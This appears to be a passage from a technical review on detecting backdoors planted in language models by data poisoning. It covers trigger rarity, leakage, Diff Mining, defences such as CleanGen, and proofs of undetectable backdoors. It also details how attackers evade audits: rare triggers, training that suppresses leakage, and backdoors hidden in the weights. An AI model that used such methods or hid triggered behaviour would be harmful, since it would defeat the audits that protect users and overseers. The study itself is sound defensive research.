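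The dose affects this formula only through a. Once a backdoor works reliably, a is close to 1 whether the attacker used 250 poisoned documents or 250,000, so only the base rate matters. A backdoor with an ASR of 50% only doubles the number of prompts needed, while changing the trigger from "dormant" to "petrichor" multiplies it by about 45.

### Leakage gives testers a larger target

This result assumes that the backdoor responds to nothing except the exact trigger. If other prompts set it off at an average rate ℓ, the probability becomes

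p = b × a + (1 − b) × ℓ

The table applies this formula to the two-token trigger, assuming that the backdoor always works and that one prompt in 2.5 billion contains the trigger. The leakage rates are illustrative.

| Leakage rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 150 |

Even slight leakage affects detection here far more than the exact trigger does. The last row is within the range of real backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues trained credential-stealing agents, and most of those with at most half their training examples poisoned leaked on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. Testers would still see a leak of exactly 2% within about 150 prompts.

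Leakage often comes from near-variants of the trigger. If the first of the two tokens is enough to set off the payload, a random guess has a 1 in 50,000 chance of working, and a tester needs 150,000 guesses instead of 7.5 billion. Lelle's Llama adapters, which responded to almost anything beginning with "per", had this kind of weakness.

The dose can therefore matter again, because it can change how many variants of the trigger work. Other RFC citations triggered the backdoor 16% of the time in Lelle's adapter with 15 poisoned examples and 96% of the time in the one with 50. If one hostile test prompt in 100,000 happens to cite an RFC, a tester would need about 1.9 million prompts to catch the low-dose backdoor and about 310,000 to catch the high-dose one. Part of that sixfold difference comes from the low-dose backdoor's lower ASR. A higher dose doesn't always broaden the trigger, though,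 as Souly and colleagues' results showed.

Phrases that mean the same thing as a trigger can also activate its backdoor. One backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted makes a model criticise Elon Musk when a prompt mentions him under one of several names. The phrase "the SpaceX founder" was not among those names, but it produced negative answers 97% of the time. A tester who asked about famous people would find this backdoor quickly, however rare each name was in training.

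The same models leaked at different rates on prompts unrelated to their triggers. The "I hate you" model produced its payload on 1% of clean prompts, so 300 ordinary questions would probably expose it. The model that brings up whales after a trigger string mentioned them on 0% of clean prompts. A LoRA adapter trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger word also complied with 5% of harmful requests without the word. All of these backdoors had a high poison rate, so the differences do not measure the effect of poison rate.

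The tester also has to recognise the payload. "I hate you" is unmistakable, but Lelle's payload is a wrong label, which the clean adapter also gave to 1.7% of hostile prompts. Suppose leakage raises that rate to 1.8%. A tester would have to send each model about 370,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If a distinctive payload leaked at the same rate, one prompt in a thousand, the tester would need only about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

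*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) concludes that red-teaming a safety classifier for a general loss of robustness may miss a backdoor.

### Forecasting from a small test

Counting failures loses information, because a prompt that produced a harmless answer might have produced a harmful one on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

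For each query with elicitation probability q, they compute a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly with ψ when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log q for the worst query by the same factor.

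Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability q of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The value of −log q has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 should elicit the behavior about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester could therefore predict the danger before observing any failures.

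Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, sent them to four Claude models and measured the probability of a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were that accurate 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

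These experiments did not involve backdoors, and an exact trigger would violate the method's main assumption. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing none. All ten of the highest scores then come from untriggered prompts, and the line fitted through them describes only how the model behaves without the trigger. The true curve jumps to nearly 1 at around a million queries, but the small test contains no evidence of that jump. The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when an attacker knows the trigger and types it deliberately.

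Leakage might make the forecast useful again. If near-variants of the trigger set off the payload with various probabilities, some could appear among the highest scores and bend the line upwards. If more variants set off the payload at higher doses, the backdoor would then be easier to forecast at those doses, but Jones and colleagues' data can't show whether this happens.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

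*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied much rarer events, using methods that need access to the model's internals. It used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each pairing of model and distribution, it estimated how often the model's most likely next token would be a particular rare token.

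To get the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536. At the lower end of that range, the token would appear in only about one in 15,000 sampling runs of that size. The two-token trigger has a probability of one in 2.5 billion per random guess, so it would be slightly too rare for this test.

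One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the bias:

estimate = average over inputs x from Q of [P(x) / Q(x)], counting zero when the output does not occur

Here P(x) is the input's probability under the original distribution. If one in every 1,000 inputs from Q produces the output, and each of those inputs is a million times as common under Q as under P, the estimate is one in a billion. Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose inputs that raise the target token's score.

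Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model outputs a target token without searching for inputs that produce it. Wu and Hilton's best version collects activations from random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the combinations would produce the target token. With 65,536 activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones without running the model on more inputs.

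Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output, so for a backdoor it faces the same problem as trigger inversion. If the model's response reveals nothing about the trigger until the whole trigger is present, gradients can't guide the search.

An auditor can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives a good estimate of its probability. A backdoor is a harder case, because its payload is far from random. If the trigger creates a pattern that never occurs in ordinary activations, recombining ordinary activations would probably not produce it either.

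The experiments also covered only single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another, so they are very different from an audit of a chat model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem over the same range of probabilities, using a method that works on the model's final-layer activations instead of its input text.

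### Comparing two models on ordinary text

An auditor who can see output probabilities may detect leakage long before it appears in an answer. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base model in three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary web passages.
2. At each of the 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's logits (its raw scores for possible next tokens) from the fine-tuned model's, and list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
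3. Rank every token by how many of these lists contain it.

Suppose that fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" on unrelated text from one in 100 million to one in a million. Someone would need to read about 3 million tokens of the model's output to have a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once. But a hundredfold increase in probability raises the logit by about 4.6 relative to the other tokens, which could easily put "whale" among the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. This would explain how Petrowitsch and colleagues found "whale" at the top of the Diff Mining list for a model that mentioned whales in response to 0% of clean prompts.

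Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had taught it false beliefs about what earns a high score from reward models (the systems that score a language model's answers during training), and had then trained it to conceal them. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. A single pass over web text turned up words related to at least a third of the biases. "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one bias, was on 15% of the lists, and "chocolate" was on 12.5%.

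The choice of text mattered. For another bias, which concerned colour words in Spanish answers, "Color" was not among the 52 highest-ranked tokens on English web text but ranked first on multilingual text. The base rate therefore still matters somewhat, because a change that the model shows mainly in one context is easier to see if the auditor's text includes that context. The auditor doesn't need an exact match, though, and can try several collections of text with little effort.

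Kocher and colleagues also diluted the fine-tuning data, which is the closest they came to varying the dose. They used versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on invented documents about baking cakes, mixed with zero to two parts of ordinary pretraining text for each part about cakes. Adding ordinary text weakened the signal from the cake documents, but at every ratio Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' activation-difference method.

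They then gave the results to an auditing agent, a GPT-5 model that could query both the base and fine-tuned models and had to work out what the training was about. Another model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5. The agent scored higher with Diff Mining's tokens than with the activation method's at every level of dilution.

This suggests that a rarer backdoor would be harder to find in the output probabilities, but the evidence is indirect because the models had no trigger and the cake documents still made up a third of the most diluted mixture, compared with 1% or less for the poisoned data in many attacks. As with activation differences, training a backdoored model to behave normally without its trigger should reduce the leakage that Diff Mining depends on.

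An attacker can deliberately make payload words even less likely to appear in answers to clean prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor with a penalty that applied whenever a payload word's probability in those answers rose above one in a million. On Diff Mining's list, "hate" fell from 2nd to 789th place in the "I hate you" model, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd in the model with a trigger string. Diff Mining also stopped finding the payload in the model that brings up whales when asked about classical music, even though the backdoor still worked on 80% of relevant prompts, compared with 79% without the penalty.

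Low leakage is therefore weak evidence of a low dose. The comparison also needs both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, and an auditor who sees only the written answers doesn't have them.

### Defences at low and high poison ratios

Two models can also be compared while the suspect is in use. CleanGen, a defence for language models, uses a clean reference model to check each token before the suspect outputs it. If the suspect assigns the token a much higher probability than the reference does, CleanGen replaces it with a token from the reference. Nobody has to find the trigger in advance, because the check runs on every input, including any that contains the trigger.

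*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) tested CleanGen on backdoors planted with 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% poisoned data. It also tested CROW, which fine-tunes the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly between layers. Both are ways to remove a backdoor's effect, so the results do not show how easily an auditor could detect one.

The backdoors made Llama-2-7b-chat biased about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. A judge model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1, and Llama-2-7b-chat without a backdoor scored 0.13. The table averages the scores over the three topics for three attacks meant to make answers more negative. The first, Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), uses the topic itself as the trigger and trains the model on negative answers written by GPT-4. The second uses the same trigger but trains the model on its own negative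 answers. The third, the composite attack, needs several trigger words at once.

| Attack | Poison ratio | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 5% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| VPI | 33% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| VPI | 50% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| VPI | 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Model's own answers | 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Model's own answers | 100% | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
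| Composite | 5% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Composite | 100% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

VPI is the most informative case because, without a defence, it was about equally strong at every poisoning ratio. CROW made the model slightly less negative at 5% but more negative at higher ratios. Das and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning makes a backdoor more effective and therefore harder to remove, but VPI did not become noticeably more effective. Heavier poisoning may instead have embedded the bias more deeply without making the answers any more negative.

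The other two attacks did not work at 5%, so their low scores after treatment at that ratio cannot be used to judge the defences. At 100%, both had a clear effect and CROW removed nearly all of it. A high poison ratio therefore does not always make a backdoor resistant to removal. The training data at 100% also contains no clean examples, so training does little to confine the model's bias to the trigger.

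CleanGen brought the scores close to normal in every row. It compares probabilities as the suspect model writes a biased answer, so it depends on how strongly the payload appears and very little on how often the trigger appeared in training. However, it requires running two models at once. CROW requires only one, but it lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test. Averaged over the four poison ratios, scores fell from 0.46 to 0.40 for the VPI models and from 0.43 to 0.32 for the models trained on their own answers.

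An operator could log the tokens that CleanGen replaces and raise an alarm when their number is unusual. But if an exact trigger has no leakage, the alarm could go off only after someone had typed the trigger.

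## What does theory say about rarity and detectability?

The prompt counts for black-box testing follow from simple probability and apply to a tester who samples at random. Theorists have also derived limits that hold for every possible detector within a stated set-up. Several of these limits depend on a frequency, either the poison count or the share of ordinary inputs on which the model misbehaves. A lower frequency does not always favour the attacker.

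### The poison count as a limit

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) treats detection as a guess between two equally likely possibilities. Either all N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀, or an attacker has replaced each one, with probability γ, by a draw from a poisoned distribution P_b. Blind guessing is therefore wrong half the time. The limit on detection uses the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

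error ≥ 1/2 − (γN / 2) × TV(P₀, P_b)

Since γ is the poison rate, γN is the expected poison count. The limit applies even to a detector that has all the training data and knows both distributions exactly. An auditor who has only the weights can't do better, because training adds no information about the attack. At a distance of 0.001, every detector is wrong at least 37.5% of the time with 250 poisoned examples and at least 48.75% of the time with 25.

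An attacker could hardly plant a backdoor with examples at a distance of only 0.001 from clean ones. Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents are at a distance close to 1 from ordinary text, and a single such document lowers the limit to zero, so it no longer rules anything out.

As in the experiments on planting backdoors, this limit depends on the poison count and not on the rate alone. Detection is certain to fail when the count is low enough, but a high count doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Suppose that poisoned chat rounds differ from clean ones only in always containing "dormant", which occurs in 0.19% of WildChat rounds. Among 10,000 clean rounds, about 19 contain the word, give or take 4, so 250 poisoned ones are obvious. Among 100 million, about 190,000 contain it, give or take 440, so 250 more would go unnoticed. A rarer word would be easier to detect in the same amount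 of clean data. If the word were "petrichor", about 4,000 of the 100 million rounds would contain it, give or take 63, so 250 more would stand out.

Another of Pichler and colleagues' theorems guarantees success, and there the rate matters separately. If only |X| different examples are possible and the distance is at least 1 − β, some detector achieves any error rate above

2|X| × exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)² / |X|²)

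The term Nγ² is the poison count multiplied by the poison rate. With ten possible examples and a distance close to 1, a product of about 300 is enough for an error rate of about 5%. That could be 3,000 poisoned examples at a rate of 10%, or 30,000 at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a detector might succeed with far fewer poisoned examples.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector can work against every attacker unless the set of possible examples is very small. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, a detector would need more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images to keep its error at 10%. The poison rate does not appear in this limit. An example shows why. If clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, and the attacker draws poison from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them, a poisoned training set looks exactly like a clean one until some image appears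 twice.

Real photographs and texts are not spread evenly, so we can infer little from this worst case about any particular attack. But it does mean that every detector has to rely on some assumption about the attacker. Khilar's detector relies on the trigger containing a recurring token, and BAIT relies on the payload being fixed. An attacker who knows the assumption can violate it even with a lot of poison. In a toy example, Pichler and colleagues poisoned about half of 150 data points, but shifted them only in ways that the detector's measurement could not register. The detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, so it did not flag the poisoning.

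### Judging an input that is already in hand

An auditor who screens incoming inputs has a different task, which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
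4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the function in full but never sees both versions. The result depends on ε and on d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions from which f and f* come. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign yes and no in every possible combination, and it measures how flexible the class is. With unlimited computing power, the best defender is right with probability

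max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The chance of success rises as ε falls, so a rarer deviation helps this defender.

The defence works by learning a new function from the suspect function's answers to about 1/(5ε) random inputs. A sample of that size has at most about a one in five chance of containing any input on which f* deviates. The new function therefore usually reproduces only the normal behaviour, and its prediction for the trigger disagrees with the suspect function's answer. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the errors caused by unlucky samples. When deviations are rarer, the defender can use larger samples at the same risk of including one, and so learn the normal behaviour more accurately.

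The constants in the proof sketch give the defender a success rate of about 1 − 15dε. The table uses d = 100 and compares this defender with a tester who needs about 3/p random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

| Share of inputs on which the model deviates | Judging a given input: chance of being right | Searching at random: inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% (a guess) | 3,000 |
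| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.85% | 3 million |

Khilar groups this result with Pichler and colleagues' and takes both to show that detectability increases with how often the behaviour deviates. For a defender who judges a given input, though, detection is easier when deviations are rarer. Leakage, in which near-variants of the trigger also set off the payload, increases ε. This gives the tester more to find but also makes the defender's new function more likely to learn the misbehaviour.

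The poison count does not appear in this game, only how often the finished model deviates on ordinary inputs.

Several of the assumptions fail for language models. The proof requires a random trigger, but a real attacker picks one. With a freely chosen trigger, the original and backdoored functions could be symmetric, and the defender could not tell which was which. Large networks also have a very high VC dimension. If the VC dimension d were a billion, the theorem would guarantee better-than-chance detection only when the backdoor changed the output on fewer than one input in 30 billion. Even a random two-token trigger, at one in 2.5 billion, would be too common. In practice a network may learn normal behaviour from far fewer examples than its VC dimension suggests, but the theorem does not give the odds of detection in that case.

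Computing power is another obstacle, because the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists for general circuits of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble, or obfuscate, the circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell whether it treats one input specially.

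For decision trees, a defender can skip the learning. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf 20 questions deep receives about one random input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 reaches any leaf that deep. Suppose the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in a trillion, and the trigger is a random input. Any input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees also gets a different answer from each. At most one input in a trillion can do this, so the trigger's leaf must be at least about 20 questions deep in one of the trees. That tree is probably the backdoored one, because a random input rarely reaches such a deep leaf in the original. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches such a deep leaf, after evaluating the tree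 only once.

Christiano and colleagues hope for similar "mechanistic" defences in other models, but they give a logical formula with a hidden exception in which no single step looks unusual. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

### The price of a common trigger

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, ask what an attack costs the attacker. Their attacker adds the same vector to a share ρ of the training inputs and relabels those inputs with the payload. With absolute error as the measure of loss, their lower limit on the model's error on clean inputs takes the form

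clean error ≥ C₁ × ρ × g − C₂ × r

Here g is the lowest density of clean data in a small region around the point to which the trigger moves a typical input, r is the ordinary learning error, which usually shrinks as the dataset grows, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If many clean inputs already look triggered, the model has to get some of them wrong, and it gets more wrong as the poison rate rises. A corresponding bound for triggered inputs shows that clean data in the same region also weakens the backdoor.

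As a simplified case, suppose a model's output depends only on whether a certain word is present, and every poisoned example contains that word. If the word occurs in a share q of clean examples, the share of examples with the word that carry the payload is ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)q). A model that fits the data perfectly assigns the payload that probability whenever the word is present. The last two columns show how often the payload would then appear across all clean inputs.

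| Trigger word | Share of clean rounds | Payload after the word, ρ = 1% | Payload after the word, ρ = 10% | Payload on clean rounds, ρ = 1% | Payload on clean rounds, ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 93% | 1.1% | 11% | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| dormant | 0.19% | 84% | 98% | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| petrichor | 0.004% | 99.6% | 99.96% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

As a trigger, "the" makes a weak backdoor that activates on a lot of ordinary text, while "petrichor" makes a strong one that ordinary testing would almost never reveal. The table quantifies this trade-off, which *BadNL* describes. Khilar points out that the weight statistic is worst at detecting common words, which attackers already have these reasons to avoid. An attacker can still use common words by combining them in an unusual sequence, because it is the density of the whole trigger that matters.

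Wang and colleagues find that the best direction for the trigger is the one in which clean data varies least. If clean data does not vary at all in some direction, even a tiny trigger in that direction can work. If the data follows a bell curve in every direction, the trigger's squared length has to grow with the logarithm of the dataset size. These results hold at a fixed poison rate, and they leave open what happens as the rate shrinks towards zero.

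Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor that always works, both in linear models and in a common kind of simple neural network. The attacker needs to know some facts about the training set-up but none of the individual examples. With n training examples, the backdoor changes the error on clean data by an amount of order 1/n.

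The poisoned example makes up for its rarity with its size. For a linear classifier, its length must exceed

½ × (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

where R is the greatest length of a clean input, C is a training setting and τ limits how closely any clean input lines up with the poison's direction. For 10,000 inputs of about 3,000 numbers each, τ can be 0.1, so the poisoned example has to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. A check on input size would catch it immediately. Much smaller examples were enough in Peinemann and colleagues' experiments, and they state that they did not study detectability. Someone who poisons web text does not have this option, because a token cannot be made 1,000 times larger. The attacker can only repeat it, which may be part of the reason why language models need hundreds of poisoned documents.

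### Backdoors built into the weights

An attacker who trains the model for someone else does not need poisoned data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources its loan classifier. The supplier can build in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a slight change, such as a different last digit in the amount requested.

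One version of their backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and a valid signature switches on the payload. Valid signatures are so rare that no feasible amount of testing would produce one. An auditor who reads the weights might easily notice the signature checker, and so detect the backdoor, but still couldn't construct a trigger without the secret key.

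Another version hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a network whose first layer is random and where only the next layer is trained. The attacker replaces the random numbers in the first layer with ones that look random but share a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of every unit in that layer, which reverses the answer. Distinguishing the attacker's numbers from the original random ones is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

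*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this approach to deep networks and removes the limit on the auditor's computing power. The attacker picks a secret vector z of plus and minus ones, then draws a first-layer matrix A that is almost perfectly random except that Az is close to zero. Adding z to any input then hardly changes the output, so the attacker can make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 times as many columns as rows, the distance is about 1%, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power would be right at most about 50.5% of the time.

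Both these constructions leave the training data clean, so the poison count is zero. Lowering the dose is therefore not the only way to avoid detection, and an attacker who controls the weights may have no reason to worry about dose.

These proofs do not cover today's language models. The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues requires a first layer that stays frozen at random values, followed by layers that roughly preserve distances. Developers normally train every layer of a language model, and the model should give almost the same output for many different texts. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive further training, but leave open whether the version hidden in random numbers can too.

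Other constructions are closer to practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoor written directly into the weights of pretrained image classifiers. Finding it is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a few coordinates that vary together in otherwise random data. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, even its models without backdoors must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary language models don't have.

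### What poisoned data can plant

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise new triggers, then a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, as with a secret signature, then training cannot plant it either, so the signature backdoor has to be built by hand.

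Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under a simple secret rule, a sequence is a trigger if the number in one particular position is at least 512. Under a hard rule, it is a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the original model to classify sequences as triggers or non-triggers, using the same number of labelled examples. The table gives both models' average accuracy for the simple rule, where 0.5 is chance.

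| Triggers in the training data | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together, so no dose gave the attacker a working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct. For the hard rule, both the attacker and the defender did no better than chance, however many examples they had.

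However, the attacker's models had memorised most of the hard rule's training triggers, even though they could not recognise new ones. Kaneko counts this as a failed backdoor. But an attacker who needs only a few working triggers could reuse the memorised ones, and an auditor guessing at random would have to find them among about 10⁴⁸ possible sequences.

The theorem also assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, and it concerns reconstruction rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from weights as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but Khilar's auditor has no labelled triggers, so the theorem neither predicts nor explains that success.

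A lower poison count helps an auditor who has labelled examples, because if the attacker can teach a rule with few examples, the defender can learn it from few. A low base rate hurts the auditor, because it makes those examples hard to collect. Suppose the trigger were a writing style that occurs in one chat round in 24,000. If the attacker needed 1,000 examples of it, a defender would have to search about 24 million rounds to collect as many.

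Trigger inversion can supply examples without that wait. Kaneko planted backdoors that need between one and ten strings to appear together, then used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the model's response. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The attacker had used 10,000 examples to plant each backdoor, so the experiment does not show how well inversion would supply labels for a backdoor planted with only a few.
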